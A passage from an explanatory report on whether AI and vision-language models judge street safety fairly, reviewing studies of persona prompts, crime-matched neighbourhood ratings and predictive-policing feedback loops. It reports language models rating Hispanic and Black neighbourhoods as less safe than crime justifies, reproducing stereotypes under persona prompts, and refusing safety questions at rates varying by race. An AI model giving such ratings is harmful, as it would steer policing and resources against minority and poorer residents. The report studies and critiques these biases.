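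A higher bar for calling a street unsafe can produce this flattening by itself. Suppose that how dangerous streets look follows a bell curve in each of two cities, with averages one standard deviation apart. A cut-off halfway between the averages makes 31% of streets unsafe in one city and 69% in the other, a difference of 38 points. If we raise the cut-off by one standard deviation, the shares fall to 7% and 31%, a difference of 24 points. The slope is then 24/38, or about 0.63, even though the streets are still ranked correctly.

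With the higher cut-off in this example, about 19% of streets count as unsafe overall, close to GPT-5.1's 18.7%. GPT-5.1's slope was 0.53, so a higher cut-off could account for most of its flattening. The same calculation with LLaVA's 5.5% gives a slope of about 0.23, which matches what Beneduce and colleagues found. Chance also flattens the slopes a little, because the average city had only 27 images.

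Beneduce and colleagues describe the low unsafe shares as a systematic bias towards calling places safe, but this depends on the researchers' choice of the median as the cut-off, which makes half the streets unsafe by definition. Place Pulse voters only chose which of two streets looked safer. If they had been asked to call each street safe or unsafe, they might have called 20% or 70% of them unsafe. The study does show that the models label fewer streets unsafe than the median cut-off does, and that the share varies between models. A city that counted its unsafe streets with Gemini would get more than four times as many as with LLaVA.

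The choice of cut-off also affects the comparison between regions. F1 scores were 22 to 29 points lower in the Global South than in the Global North. Voters rated the southern cities less safe on average, so a model that labels most images "safe" makes more errors there, even if it interprets the images equally well. The voters' backgrounds may matter too. Beneduce and colleagues say that most voters were from the Global North, but the published shares are too incomplete to confirm this. They place 41% of volunteers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada and 27% in India and Brazil, and the rest were in countries whose shares are not listed.

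### Asking the model to be someone else

Beneduce and colleagues then repeated the test with persona prompts, which tell a model to judge as a person of a given gender, age or ethnicity. The prompts differed only in their opening sentence, such as "Assume the role of a female person". The table shows the percentage of images that each model classified as unsafe.

| Persona | LLaVA | Gemini | Qwen | GPT-5.1 |
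|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (neutral) | 5.9 | 25.5 | 21.6 | 18.8 |
| Male | 8.9 | 26.7 | 23.7 | 24.5 |
| Female | 12.6 | 43.3 | 31.2 | 46.5 |
| Young | 21.6 | 43.1 | 26.6 | 29.5 |
| Middle-aged | 10.6 | 31.5 | 25.8 | 24.4 |
| Elderly | 8.9 | 43.0 | 33.7 | 41.3 |
| White | 7.2 | 23.2 | 21.6 | 21.3 |
| Middle Eastern or North African | 15.9 | 24.3 | 24.9 | 19.8 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 10.8 | 26.2 | 27.1 | 22.8 |
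| Hispanic | 13.6 | 25.2 | 29.2 | 23.6 |
| Native American | 43.9 | 42.6 | 40.3 | 25.1 |
| Black | 27.6 | 23.4 | 44.0 | 29.2 |

Every model rated more images unsafe when prompted to answer as a woman than as a man, with gaps of 4 to 22 percentage points. A Native American persona raised the unsafe share by 6 to 38 points compared with the neutral prompt. A Black persona raised it by 10 to 22 points in three models but lowered it by 2 points in Gemini. Age had no consistent effect, since GPT-5.1 rated far more images unsafe as an elderly person than as a young one, while LLaVA did the opposite.

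These prompts change the imagined observer but not the image, so they don't test whether a model gives lower scores to streets where Black or Native American people live. They also don't show how real members of these groups judge streets. Place Pulse has no votes labelled by group for these images, and only about five of the 1,000 participants (0.5%) in Quintana and colleagues' survey identified as Native American or Alaska Native. The models also contradict one another. GPT-5.1 predicts that elderly people see more danger in these images than young people do, and LLaVA predicts that they see less, so at least one of them is wrong.

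Beneduce and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether a persona moves a model's answers closer to a group's real views or calls up a stereotype of that group as fearful or at risk. The keywords don't show which is happening either. Keywords from the female personas more often referred to isolation, poor lighting and the absence of pedestrians, which fits what women say in surveys, but a model could have learned that from text about women's fears.

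The researchers also conclude that the neutral prompt produces answers most like those of a male, middle-aged, white or lighter-skinned observer. The neutral answers matched the male persona's on 94 to 97% of images and the female persona's on 74 to 94%. This mostly restates that the male persona changed fewer answers. A persona that raises the unsafe share by 26 points must differ from the neutral answer on at least 26% of images. Even the male persona raised the unsafe share in every model, so part of the effect may come from mentioning any person. An irrelevant persona, such as a left-handed person, would have been a useful comparison.

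The personas changed how many places the models rated unsafe much more than they changed the order of the cities. For Gemini, Qwen and GPT-5.1, the correlation between a persona's ranking of the 56 cities and the neutral ranking averaged at least 0.90. The lowest correlation for any of these three was 0.77, for GPT-5.1 with the persona of a woman. A persona therefore mostly changes the threshold for rating a place unsafe.

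Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Culturally uneven urban perception in large language models*, found a similar default viewpoint when they varied culture instead of gender or age. They had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each describe and score 3,000 street images from around the world, both with a neutral prompt and from the viewpoint of each of seven world regions. The neutral answers were closest to those from the viewpoint of Europe and Northern America, while the viewpoint of sub-Saharan Africa changed the scores most.

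Safety was the second most sensitive of the six qualities, after wealth. A regional viewpoint moved the safety scores by an average of 0.13 to 0.19 standard deviations, depending on the model. The change is fairly small for one image, but it is systematic, so averaging over thousands of images wouldn't remove it.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the models against the group scores from Quintana and colleagues' survey. They checked whether a model's choice between two images changed from group to group in the same way as people's choices did. Across all six qualities, the model made the same choice for every group in 81.7% of cases. It reproduced the human pattern in only 2.2% and reversed it in another 2.2%.

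This result is compatible with the large persona effects in the other study. If a persona lowers the safety scores of both images in a pair, the model will call more images unsafe and still choose the same one. The 81.7% may exaggerate the models' failure, since the group scores are noisy and some of the human differences that the models missed may have been due to chance.

A small benchmark from Montreal suggests that these models have difficulty judging safety as people do. For *Do Vision-Language Models See Urban Scenes as People Do?* (Mushkani, 2025), 12 people from seven community organisations described 100 scenes, half of them photographs and half realistic synthetic images, using a form that covered 30 aspects, from vegetation and seating to overall impression. Seven models then filled in the same form. The best, Claude Sonnet, had an average agreement score of 0.31, where 1 would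 mean it always matched the human consensus.

The benchmark has no directly comparable figure for how well one person would match the others, so it is hard to know how bad 0.31 is. Most models did worse on subjective impressions than on visible facts, and they generally did better where people agreed. The form did not ask how safe each place looked, but if the same pattern applies to safety, the models will be least reliable on streets where people disagree about safety.

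### Does the average describe anyone?

Defenders of perceived-safety scores usually argue that a broad average is useful even if individuals disagree, because personal quirks cancel out and leave a shared impression that another group would reproduce. The high agreement between separate sets of votes in Place Pulse 1.0 supports this.

*Whose Experience is it Anyway?* (Sanatani, 2025) provides data that can test the defence. Sanatani asked 94 people from 19 countries to place seven street images from each of four cities on a scale from unsafe to safe. Everyone saw the same images in the same order. The intraclass correlation, which measures how closely individual people agree, ranged from 0.09 for New York to 0.21 for Boston. Age, sex, race and nationality did not explain the disagreement.

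If *r* is the agreement between individuals, a standard formula gives the expected correlation between the averages of two separate groups of *k* people:

reliability = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

For New York, with *r* = 0.09 and *k* = 94, the result is 0.90, and for Boston it is 0.96. So the defence is right that an average can be very stable even when people disagree strongly.

But a stable average can be a poor guide to any one person's ratings. The expected correlation between one person's ratings and the average of a very large group is the square root of *r*. This gives 0.30 for New York and 0.46 for Boston. In New York, the average would therefore explain only about 9% of the variation in one person's ratings.

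Much of the disagreement also reflects people's consistent personal views rather than carelessness. When people rated the New York images again at the end of the session, their two sets of safety ratings had a correlation of 0.55. Roughly 9% of the variation in the ratings was therefore a view that everyone shared, 46% was each person's own consistent view, and 45% was inconsistency. Some people may have remembered their first answers, which would make their views look more consistent than they are. The study also used only 28 images, and people might agree more about streets that differ more obviously.

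Some raters held directly opposite views. In Mumbai, one cluster of people rated greener scenes as safer (correlation 0.66), while another rated them as less safe (−0.51). In Amsterdam, people at one extreme rated a wide highway as very safe and a narrow street as very unsafe, and people at the other extreme did the reverse. If the two Amsterdam groups were the same size, averaging their ratings would give both streets a middling score that reflected neither group's view.

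A score can be useful for forecasting crime without representing anyone's sense of safety, as long as it improves the predictions. But a city that wants to know where residents are afraid to walk needs a score that reflects how those residents feel. The Stockholm comparison is the more relevant test for that purpose, and it found that scores averaged over hundreds of images per area explained about 8% of the variation in how safe residents felt.

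## Do the scores mark streets down for the race or income of residents?

Perceived-safety scores may well mark streets down for the race or income of residents, but there is little direct evidence either way. No published test seems to have changed only the apparent race or income of a street's residents in an image and measured the change in the score. The suspicion arises partly because people perceive more crime and disorder in neighbourhoods with more Black residents than measured conditions explain, and perception models learn from people's judgements. Some language models, given only neighbourhoods' names, also rate those with more Hispanic residents as less safe than others with similar crime rates and incomes.

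Social bias here means a difference in scores that follows residents' race or income and isn't justified by risk. Low average scores in poor or minority neighbourhoods are not enough to show it, because the streets themselves may differ. Boston University describes a national study of Street View images that found fewer neglected buildings and more greenery in mostly white neighbourhoods than in others. A model that responded only to neglect and greenery would score the white neighbourhoods higher without using any information about race. To find social bias, researchers need to compare streets in the same condition and with the same risk whose residents differ in race or income.

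### How people judge neighbourhoods

Quillian and Pager (2001), in *Black Neighbors, Higher Crime?*, compared residents' views of local crime with crime figures in Chicago, Seattle and Baltimore. The Chicago data came from a 1978 telephone survey with 2,796 usable respondents in eight parts of the city. The researchers measured perceived crime by combining answers to three questions: how satisfied people were with the neighbourhood's safety, how big a problem street crime was, and how much crime there was nearby. They estimated how perceived crime varied with the percentage of residents who were Black men aged 12 to 29.

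They controlled for actual crime using the number of crimes per 1,000 residents in police records and the share of survey respondents in each census tract who had been victims, including victims of unreported crimes. They also controlled for poverty and affluence, and later for residents' complaints about noise and insults and for staff ratings of broken windows, litter and neglected lawns.

Without the crime and income controls, an increase of one standard deviation in the share of young Black men went with an increase of 0.30 standard deviations in perceived crime. With those controls, the increase was 0.23, compared with 0.09 for an increase of one standard deviation in the police crime rate. Controlling for noise and insults reduced the effect by about another 15%, and controlling for the ratings of physical condition barely changed it.

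In Seattle, the share of young Black men had a smaller effect (0.057) than the crime rate (0.076). The effect of the share of young Black men was close to zero among Black respondents in Seattle, but in Chicago it was about the same for Black and white respondents.

These controls depend on accurate crime figures. Suppose perceptions depend only on true crime, which has a correlation of 0.75 with the share of Black residents. Suppose police figures capture 80% of the variation in true crime, with errors unrelated to race. A regression of perceptions on the police figures and the share of Black residents would then give standardised effects of 0.71 and 0.27 respectively, even though race has no influence on perceptions.

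Imperfect crime figures probably can't explain the whole Chicago result, though. The share of young Black men had the larger effect there, and in this simplified model the police figures would have to miss about three-quarters of the variation in true crime to produce the same ratio.

In *Seeing Disorder* (2004), Robert Sampson and Stephen Raudenbush compared residents' reports of disorder in about 500 Chicago block groups with what independent observers had recorded on the same streets. Residents reported more disorder where more minority and poor people lived, even after the researchers accounted for the observed disorder. This result is more worrying for image scores than the one about crime, because litter and graffiti are visible in a photograph. It suggests that people can judge the same litter differently depending on where it is. Residents may also know about disorder that the observers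 missed, such as what happens at night.

A randomised experiment avoids most of these problems. *In the eye of the beholder* showed everyone the same neighbourhoods, but with white residents, Black residents or a mix. Respondents rated housing costs, upkeep, safety, the trend in house prices and the quality of schools. White respondents gave higher ratings on four of these five measures when the residents were white, and their ratings of the mixed version fell in between. White respondents who endorsed negative stereotypes about Black people were more likely to give low ratings to the neighbourhoods with Black residents. The buildings were identical, so differences in upkeep can't explain the result.

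### How a perception model could inherit the bias

A model trained on votes can learn any bias that the raters share. If raters vote against streets that they associate with Black or poor residents, the model will give lower scores to whatever visible features those streets have in common. Testing the model on votes held back from training won't reveal this bias, because those votes contain it too. But most Place Pulse 2.0 voters were outside the United States, and many of them may not have known who tends to live on which kinds of American street.

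Researchers can sometimes measure raters' bias separately from their random errors. In *Trucks Don’t Mean Trump*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Chen and colleagues (2022) analysed 16 million guesses about whether a neighbourhood had voted for Donald Trump or Joe Biden, each based on one Street View image. They trained a model to estimate the best possible guess from each image, then used it to split people's errors into bias, variance and noise. Doing the same for safety would be harder because nobody has a complete count of the crimes on each street, whereas elections have official results for each neighbourhood.

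People in the image could also affect the score. This is less likely with street view imagery than with ordinary photographs, because the streets are often nearly empty and Liu and colleagues note that the platforms automatically blur faces. But pedestrians' clothes are still visible, and a shop sign in Spanish could indicate who lives nearby.

Housing is probably a more important cue, since almost every residential street image shows some. In Place Pulse 1.0, the images people judged safer were mostly those they judged more upper-class. *Digital Divides in Scene Recognition* (2024) tested vision models on nearly a million images of homes. The models were less accurate and less confident on poorer homes, and more likely to give them potentially offensive labels. GPT-4V also showed these differences. A home's apparent wealth can therefore affect a model's output, although the study tested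 scene recognition rather than safety scores. In a segregated city, scoring cheaper housing lower would also lower the scores of some racial groups' neighborhoods more than others'.

Vision-language models may also pick up bias from the text they were trained on. If the prompt names a neighbourhood, or the model can identify it from the image, the answer may reflect what people have written about the place. Older models such as Streetscore were not trained on such text.

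Old images could add a different kind of error, because they can miss recent repairs or neglect and so make the score too low or too high. Wang (2025), in *Street View for Whom*, found that the age of Google's images in the United States was associated with an area's median income and racial composition.

### What researchers have tested on street images

Researchers could test for this bias directly with an existing method. *Diversity beyond density* (2022) covered the people, cars and sky in street images with white masks before predicting safety scores, though to prepare the images rather than to test for bias. Comparing scores with and without the masks, in neighbourhoods with different residents, would show how much the visible people affect the scores, but not how much the housing does.

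Another option is to edit one feature of an image. *Robots in the City* (2026) points out that most earlier studies compared different real streets, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of one feature. Newer studies use generative AI to make matched pairs of images, such as the same street by day and by night.

Tang and Law (2026), in *How Many Visual Levers Drive Urban Perception?*, used this approach on 50 scenes from five cities. They kept an edit only if it changed a limited part of the image and the result still showed the same place and looked realistic and plausible. Edits to physical maintenance and transport infrastructure caused the largest changes in an automated measure of safety. They have not yet checked these results against people's votes.

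Salesses told Planetizen that removing trash from images raised perceived safety by 30%. This is some evidence that visible upkeep can affect people's judgements of safety even when the place and its residents stay the same. But none of these experiments changed who appeared to live there.

Comparing scores with census data is also not enough to show bias. The Stockholm regressions by Abraham and colleagues and Ceccato and colleagues adjust for income, but income is correlated with many visible differences between streets, so an income coefficient can't separate bias from a response to upkeep. The persona prompts described earlier can't separate the two either.

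### A test of neighbourhood names

*Is Your Neighborhood Safe?* (Nguyen and Lin, 2026) is the most detailed recent test of place-based bias in AI safety ratings, though it uses no images. Nguyen and Lin asked seven language models to rate how safe it was to walk alone at night in 186 neighbourhoods, 77 in Chicago and 109 in Los Angeles, on a scale from 1 (extremely dangerous) to 10 (extremely safe).

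Each prompt identified the neighbourhood by its name, its coordinates or both. The researchers calculated each rating by averaging the ten possible answers, weighted by the probability the model gave to each, so a model that gave a 60% probability to 4 and 40% to 5 would have a rating of 4.4. If the models based their risk ratings on location, the ratings should have varied about as much when the prompts gave coordinates as when they gave names.

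Most of the models gave almost the same rating everywhere when they had only coordinates. In Chicago, DeepSeek V4's ratings had a standard deviation of 0.12 points with coordinates and 1.67 with names. GPT-4o was the main exception, with standard deviations of 0.67 and 1.49.

The neighbourhood names carried information about risk. In Chicago, every model gave lower ratings to neighbourhoods with more violent crime, with rank correlations from −0.38 to −0.80. Adding the name also lowered the rating more where a higher percentage of residents were Black.

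The Chicago results can't show whether the models rated Black neighbourhoods as less safe than their actual risk justified. The percentage of Black residents there correlates with the violent crime rate at 0.75, so a model that responded only to crime would give similar ratings to one that responded only to race. After Nguyen and Lin controlled for crime and income, only GPT-4o showed a clear racial penalty.

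In Los Angeles, crime and the percentage of Hispanic residents are less closely linked, so it is easier to separate their effects. Nguyen and Lin used the regression

*rating* = *a* + *b*₁ × *crime* + *b*₂ × *percent Hispanic* + *b*₃ × *log income* + *error*

with crime, percent Hispanic and log income measured in standard deviations. A negative *b*₂ means that, of two neighbourhoods with the same crime rate and income, the one with more Hispanic residents tends to get a lower rating. It was negative for all seven models, and every 95% confidence interval excluded zero.

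| Model | Correlation of rating with violent crime | *b*₂ (points) | Gap in crime-matched pairs (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.40 | −0.06 | −0.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.58 | −0.29 | −0.76 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.12 | −0.19 | −0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −0.38 | −0.62 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.57 | −0.44 | −1.19 |
| GPT-4o | −0.73 | −0.49 | −1.87 |
| DeepSeek V4 | −0.70 | −0.52 | −2.30 |

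For GPT-4o-mini, the regression implies that a neighbourhood where 78% of residents are Hispanic would be rated 1.14 points lower than one with the same crime rate and income where 11% are. Nguyen and Lin attribute this difference purely to who lives there. That is a bit too strong, since a regression can't rule out differences it doesn't include, such as street lighting. Their count of violent crime also includes intimate-partner offences, which are a poor guide to the danger of walking outside at night. If the crime figures measure that danger poorly, some of the remaining effect of percent Hispanic could reflect real risk, as in the earlier example of imperfect police figures.

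The demographic effect doesn't seem to depend on how well known a neighbourhood is. Nguyen and Lin controlled for each neighbourhood's Wikipedia page views and for how often its name appeared in a large public collection of training text. Neither control weakened the effect in any model.

Most of the seven models date from 2024, but the newest, DeepSeek V4, had the largest gap in crime-matched pairs. There is therefore no sign that the problem has disappeared in newer models.

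### Crime-matched pairs

Nguyen and Lin made a more direct comparison by pairing Los Angeles neighbourhoods with similar violent crime rates. In each pair, at least 50% of residents were Hispanic in one neighbourhood and at most 25% were in the other. They chose the pairs to make the total difference in violent crime rates as small as possible, and discarded any pair whose rates differed by more than half a standard deviation. This left 28 pairs, with an average difference of about 9 violent crimes per 1,000 residents.

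All seven models rated the neighbourhoods with more Hispanic residents lower on average than the matched neighbourhoods. When given only coordinates, six of the seven showed no clear gap. GPT-4o still showed a gap of 0.34 points, compared with 1.87 when given names.

The pairs match neighbourhoods on crime but not on income, so some of the gap may be a penalty for poverty instead of ethnicity. This could explain why some models have such large gaps in the table. DeepSeek V4's gap is 2.30 points, while the regression, which controls for income, gives a gap of only 1.35 points between a neighbourhood that is 78% Hispanic and one that is 11% Hispanic.

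Chicago had only eight suitable pairs, because few of its neighbourhoods with a low percentage of Black residents have high crime. Three of the seven models had slightly positive gaps in the main analysis, and none of the gaps was statistically clear, though Nguyen and Lin describe them as pointing in the expected direction. Looser matching rules gave up to 23 pairs and mostly negative gaps, but the average difference in crime within a pair rose from 28.5 to 139 per 1,000 residents, so the pairs were no longer closely matched on crime.

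### Could the ratings just reflect policing?

Police records partly depend on where officers patrol, so the ratings could reflect police activity instead of violence. To check this, Nguyen and Lin compared homicides, which police almost always record, with discretionary offences such as drug possession and trespassing, which officers mostly find by looking for them. If the ratings reflected police activity, neighbourhoods with more recorded discretionary offences should get lower ratings than others with the same homicide rate.

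The scores didn't mark streets down for residents' race or income in Los Angeles. Among neighbourhoods with the same rate of discretionary offences, those with more homicides got lower ratings from every model, with partial correlations from −0.18 to −0.73. Among neighbourhoods with the same homicide rate, those with more discretionary offences got slightly higher ratings. But the Los Angeles data leave out drug offences, so they cover only a small part of discretionary policing. Chicago's data include drug offences, but homicide and discretionary offence rates have a correlation of 0.89 there, which makes their effects hard to separate.

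The homicide check suggests that the models' low safety ratings follow violence more than patrols, but it doesn't show that the ratings are proportionate to the violence. Nguyen and Lin also mapped where GPT-4o-mini's ratings were lower than the homicide rate would predict, and the South and West Sides of Chicago, which have high percentages of Black residents, still stood out. The map is weaker evidence than the Los Angeles regression because race and risk are hardest to separate in Chicago.

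### Why hiding the name doesn't solve the problem

Removing the neighbourhoods' names removes most of the bias but also most of the accuracy. Suppose the fair ratings for three neighbourhoods are 7, 5 and 4, and a model given their names rates them 7, 5 and 3. Without the names, it might rate all three 5. It would no longer rate the third neighbourhood too low, but it would also fail to separate the safest from the most dangerous.

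Adding crime statistics doesn't reliably fix this. When Nguyen and Lin told GPT-4o-mini how each neighbourhood's crime rate ranked within the city, the correlation between the effect of the name and the percentage of Black residents in Chicago weakened from −0.50 to −0.33. In Los Angeles, the correlation for Hispanic residents strengthened from −0.59 to −0.68.

The ratings seem to depend on the neighbourhood's name. Nguyen and Lin asked GPT-4o-mini about neighbourhoods but named the wrong city, such as "the Englewood neighborhood of Los Angeles" for Chicago's Englewood. These ratings had a correlation of 0.89 with those for the right city.

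None of this shows how the same models would rate a photograph of Englewood. An image gives a model evidence about the street itself, which could reduce its reliance on reputation. But if the prompt also names the neighbourhood, the name could lower the perceived-safety score in the same way. Leaving out the name prevents this only if the model can't identify the place from the image.

### Changing a face instead of a street

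In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) did change race in images, but they tested judgements about people rather than streets. They started with 48 photographs of people in six occupations and edited each face to produce ten versions, covering five racial groups and two genders, while keeping the clothes, pose and background the same.

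To measure "perceived safety", the researchers showed each model two versions of the same photograph. They asked it to imagine needing directions on the street and to choose the person it would feel more comfortable approaching. They asked about each pair twice, with the order reversed, and kept only consistent answers.

The models tended to choose women over men. Race also affected the choices, but the order of the racial groups varied between models. For each pairing of groups, the researchers measured how far the results were from an even split. The average distance ranged from 0.18 for Gemini to 0.29 for Qwen. A distance of 0.29 means one group won 79% of the comparisons. With at most 48 comparisons per pairing, chance alone would give an average distance of about 0.06. The choices were more one-sided when the models judged who earned more, with distances of 0.38 to 0.43.

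The prompt told the models to imitate how people might judge others, even if those judgements reflected stereotypes. The results may therefore show more about which stereotypes the models can reproduce than about how they would judge people without that instruction. However, Chen and colleagues report similar results with other wordings. The models also refused to answer the safety question more often than the other two questions, and the refusals varied somewhat by race.

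The experiment shows that changing a face can change a vision-language model's answer even when the rest of the image stays almost the same. It doesn't show that a pedestrian's race changes a street's score, because the faces here were clear and central, while those in street view imagery are usually small and blurred. A comparable street test would compare safety scores for images with the same buildings but different people on the pavement.

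### When is a low score fair to a poor street?

A street with broken windows and piles of rubbish may get a low score because of its condition, whoever lives there. That seems fair as a description of how the street looks. But the score penalizes poverty if it also falls for signs of low income that are not signs of neglect or danger, such as small houses or cheap building materials. If two streets are equally clean, well lit and well repaired, and have the same crime risk, the one with cheaper homes should not get a lower score.

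Vision-language models' explanations mix cues about a street's condition with cues about what its residents can afford. In the keywords that Beneduce and colleagues collected, maintenance, greenery, order and residential character went with "safe", while deterioration, isolation and poor lighting went with "unsafe". Deterioration describes a street's condition, but greenery and residential character depend partly on what kind of neighbourhood people can afford. A well-kept block of flats above a row of shops may have little of either. Keywords are only a rough guide to what caused a rating, so researchers would need edited images to measure the effect of each cue.

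Suppose a model gives every street 6.0 points, then subtracts 1.0 for visible neglect and 0.5 for cheap-looking housing. In a poor neighbourhood, 40% of the streets are neglected and all have cheap-looking housing, so the average score is 5.1. In a rich one, 10% are neglected and none has cheap-looking housing, so the average is 5.9. Neglect accounts for 0.3 points of the 0.8-point difference, and the penalty for cheap-looking housing accounts for the other 0.5. Comparing average scores with income would show only the total difference. To measure the housing penalty separately, researchers would have to compare streets in the same condition.

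Whether it is fair to mark a street down for neglect also depends on what the score is for. Someone deciding which streets need repairs would want neglected streets to score low, but someone predicting crime needs evidence that neglected streets in that neighbourhood have more crime.

A lower score for a run-down street may carry real information, even if poverty is part of the reason for the street's condition. In *Community Perception*, O'Brien and Wilson argue that well-maintained buildings indicate strong ties between neighbours, which affect crime. They showed people photographs of unfamiliar neighbourhoods in Binghamton, New York, and found that viewers could judge the neighbourhoods' social quality from the physical structures.

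But the link may not be equally strong everywhere. Hipp examines this in *How concentrated disadvantage moderates the built environment and crime relationship*, using Street View measurements of fences, walls, buildings and greenery on more than 66,000 street segments in Los Angeles. A building in a rich area might look neglected because it is empty and nobody is watching it, while one in a poor area might look neglected because the landlord won't pay for paint. Suppose neglected streets had two more crimes a year than other streets in a rich area, but no more in a poor area. A model that learned the link in the rich area would then predict too much crime on neglected streets in the poor area.

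## How could relying on these scores mislead a city?

A city that relies on perceived-safety scores could send police to streets that look poor instead of streets where people are at risk. It could overlook dangerous places that look pleasant. It could also confuse fear with crime and expect a tidier street to have fewer robberies. Police records may not reveal these mistakes, because officers find more crime where they patrol more.

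It is unclear whether any police force uses perceived-safety scores in its forecasts. The crime models described earlier that use these scores, such as CrimeMind and the Toronto model, are research projects. The closest system in use is probably the "blight score" that Dallas introduced in 2026. It flags property conditions such as tall grass and litter, but doesn't measure perceived safety or crime.

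### Patrolling the wrong streets

If the police in Chaoyang, the Beijing district described earlier, had patrolled only the streets that looked less safe than average, they would have covered about 52% of all streets, but only 47% of the streets with a recorded theft and 45% of those with a recorded violent crime. Picking the same number of streets at random would have covered about 52% of both groups on average.

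If a city assigned police patrols by these scores, run-down streets with little crime would get more policing than the risk justifies, and attractive streets with a lot of crime would get too little protection. If cheap housing also lowers a street's score, the unnecessary patrols would go mainly to poorer areas.

Even where lower perceived-safety scores go with more crime on average, they can be a poor way to choose between places. If Stockholm used the scores to judge which of two otherwise similar areas had more recorded crime, it would be wrong about 46% of the time.

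Giving the score a small weight reduces the damage but doesn't remove it. Forecasts are often used to make a list, such as the 200 areas that will get extra patrols. A slightly low safety score could move an area ranked 205th on past crime onto that list, displacing an area with more past crime.

### Mistaking fear for crime

If fear keeps people off a street after dark, the city has a good reason to find out why they are afraid and do something about it, even if there is little crime there. But measures that reduce fear may not reduce crime, so the city needs to know which of the two it is trying to reduce.

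The score is most likely to mislead a city that uses it to judge its own work. Suppose the city plants trees and repaints the shopfronts on a street with 12 robberies a year. The score rises from 4.5 to 5.5, but there are still 12 robberies the next year. Going by the score, the city would conclude that the project made the street safer, and it might even move patrols elsewhere.

A higher score might not mean that people are less afraid, either. One perception model described earlier rated forest-lined highways as very safe, so planting trees could raise a street's score without making anyone more willing to walk there. To find out what the project achieved, the city would need to count robberies and ask residents how safe they feel.

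### How police records can hide the mistake

A city can normally check its forecasts against recorded crime, but this doesn't work well if the forecasts influence where crime gets recorded.

As an illustration, take two areas, A and B, with the same amount of true crime. Police record only the crime that they come across on patrol, so an area with 60% of the patrols has 60% of the recorded crime. Area A looks less safe, and the safety score implies that 70% of the crime is there. Each year, the city sets A's share of patrols using the formula

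*next year's patrol share* = 0.8 × *A's share of recorded crime* + 0.2 × 0.7

The table shows A's share of patrols when the city starts by dividing them equally. The last column assumes that half of all records come from the public, who report equal amounts of crime in A and B regardless of where police patrol.

| Year | All records follow patrols | Half of records come from the public |
|---|---|---|
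| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.572 | 0.556 |
| 4 | 0.598 | 0.562 |
| Long run | 0.70 | 0.57 |

If all records follow patrols, A eventually gets 70% of the patrols, although it has only 50% of the crime. The score alone determines this final share, even though its weight is only 0.2. A lower weight would slow the shift but not change the final share. With a weight of 0.05, the shift would take about 14 years instead of three to reach its halfway point.

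Comparing the score with police records would mislead the city further. In the first year, the score assigns 70% of the crime to A and the records show 50%, so the score looks wrong. In the long run, the records also show 70%, and an analyst could conclude that the score was right all along.

Reports from the public limit the error. With these reports, A's share of patrols settles at about 57% and its share of recorded crime at about 53%. The score's weight also matters more, since a weight of 0.05 would leave A with only about 52% of patrols.

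The same arithmetic also supports using a score. Suppose the police already send 70% of their patrols to A out of habit. If they rely only on their own records, they will keep sending 70% there indefinitely. A score that correctly attributed 50% of the crime to A would gradually bring the patrols back to an equal split. So an input that doesn't depend on patrols can correct a biased record, but only if it is accurate. Perceived-safety scores match recorded crime only weakly, so a city shouldn't assume that they would help.

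### Research on feedback

The best-known study of this problem, Lum and Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016), tested PredPol, a program that forecasts where crime will occur so that police can decide where to patrol. Lum and Isaac gave its algorithm drug crime reports from Oakland, California, for 2010, as Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias* describes. They compared the results with an estimate of where drug users lived, based on public health data.

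The algorithm would have disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods, according to The Markup (2021). Working at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), Lum and Isaac also simulated what would happen if officers found additional crime in the places they were sent to. The algorithm then recommended those places more and more. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) adds that this would happen even if the original records were representative.

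There are two reasonable objections to the Oakland result. First, people don't always use or buy drugs near home, so a map of where users live is an imperfect map of drug crime. HRDAG considers it close enough because about 65% of the incidents involved possession rather than selling. Second, PredPol told Mic that it leaves drug crimes out of its forecasts because officers can enforce drug laws selectively (*(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*).

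The second objection seems stronger. Police usually learn about a burglary from the victim, not by looking for it themselves. The Oakland study therefore shows how the loop could work for an offence especially prone to it, and the effect on a burglary forecast could be much smaller.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models patrol decisions as draws from an urn with red balls for area A and black balls for area B. Each day, the police draw a ball to decide where to send an officer, then put it back. If the officer finds a crime, the police add another ball of the same colour.

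When both areas have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a random value whose likely range depends on the starting balls. For example, if the urn starts with 60 red and 40 black balls from old records, A's long-run share will usually be between 50% and 70%. The police can't discover that the areas are equal by collecting more years of data, because each new record depends on where they chose to go.

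The result is more extreme when the crime rates differ. If an officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one area and an 11% chance in the other, the police eventually send every patrol to the second area. Ensign and colleagues think patrols should be proportional to crime, which would put 48% of them in the first area and 52% in the second. A city might reasonably want to give its worst areas more than a proportional share, but few people would defend leaving the other area with no patrols.

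Ensign and colleagues then applied the model to the two Oakland neighbourhoods with the most recorded drug crime. They estimated 3.69 incidents of drug use a day in one and 2.82 in the other, so the first should get 56.7% of the patrols. When the model learned only from crimes that officers discovered, it sent all the patrols there. When it gave equal weight to reports from the public, the error was much smaller, and their formula implies that the first neighbourhood's share would settle at about 60%.

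The true error could be larger than those three points. The model assumes that people report crime at the same rate everywhere and that patrols don't affect what they report. If residents of one neighbourhood report less crime because they trust the police less, their reports no longer shift patrols towards the correct allocation.

### Can better use of the records stop the loop?

PredPol's algorithm comes from a model of earthquake aftershocks. It assumes that each crime makes others nearby more likely for a while. The expected number of crimes per day in an area is

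*rate* = *μ* + the sum, over past crimes, of *θω* × *e*^(−*ω* × *days since the crime*)

where *μ* is the area's background rate, *θ* is the number of further crimes that each crime leads to, and *ω* is how quickly the effect fades. With *θ* = 0.2 and *ω* = 0.1, for instance, a crime adds 0.02 to the daily rate at first and about 0.007 after ten days. The equation treats every recorded incident in the same way. If officers record ten more offences because they spent more time in an area, the forecast rises just as it would if there had been ten more offences.

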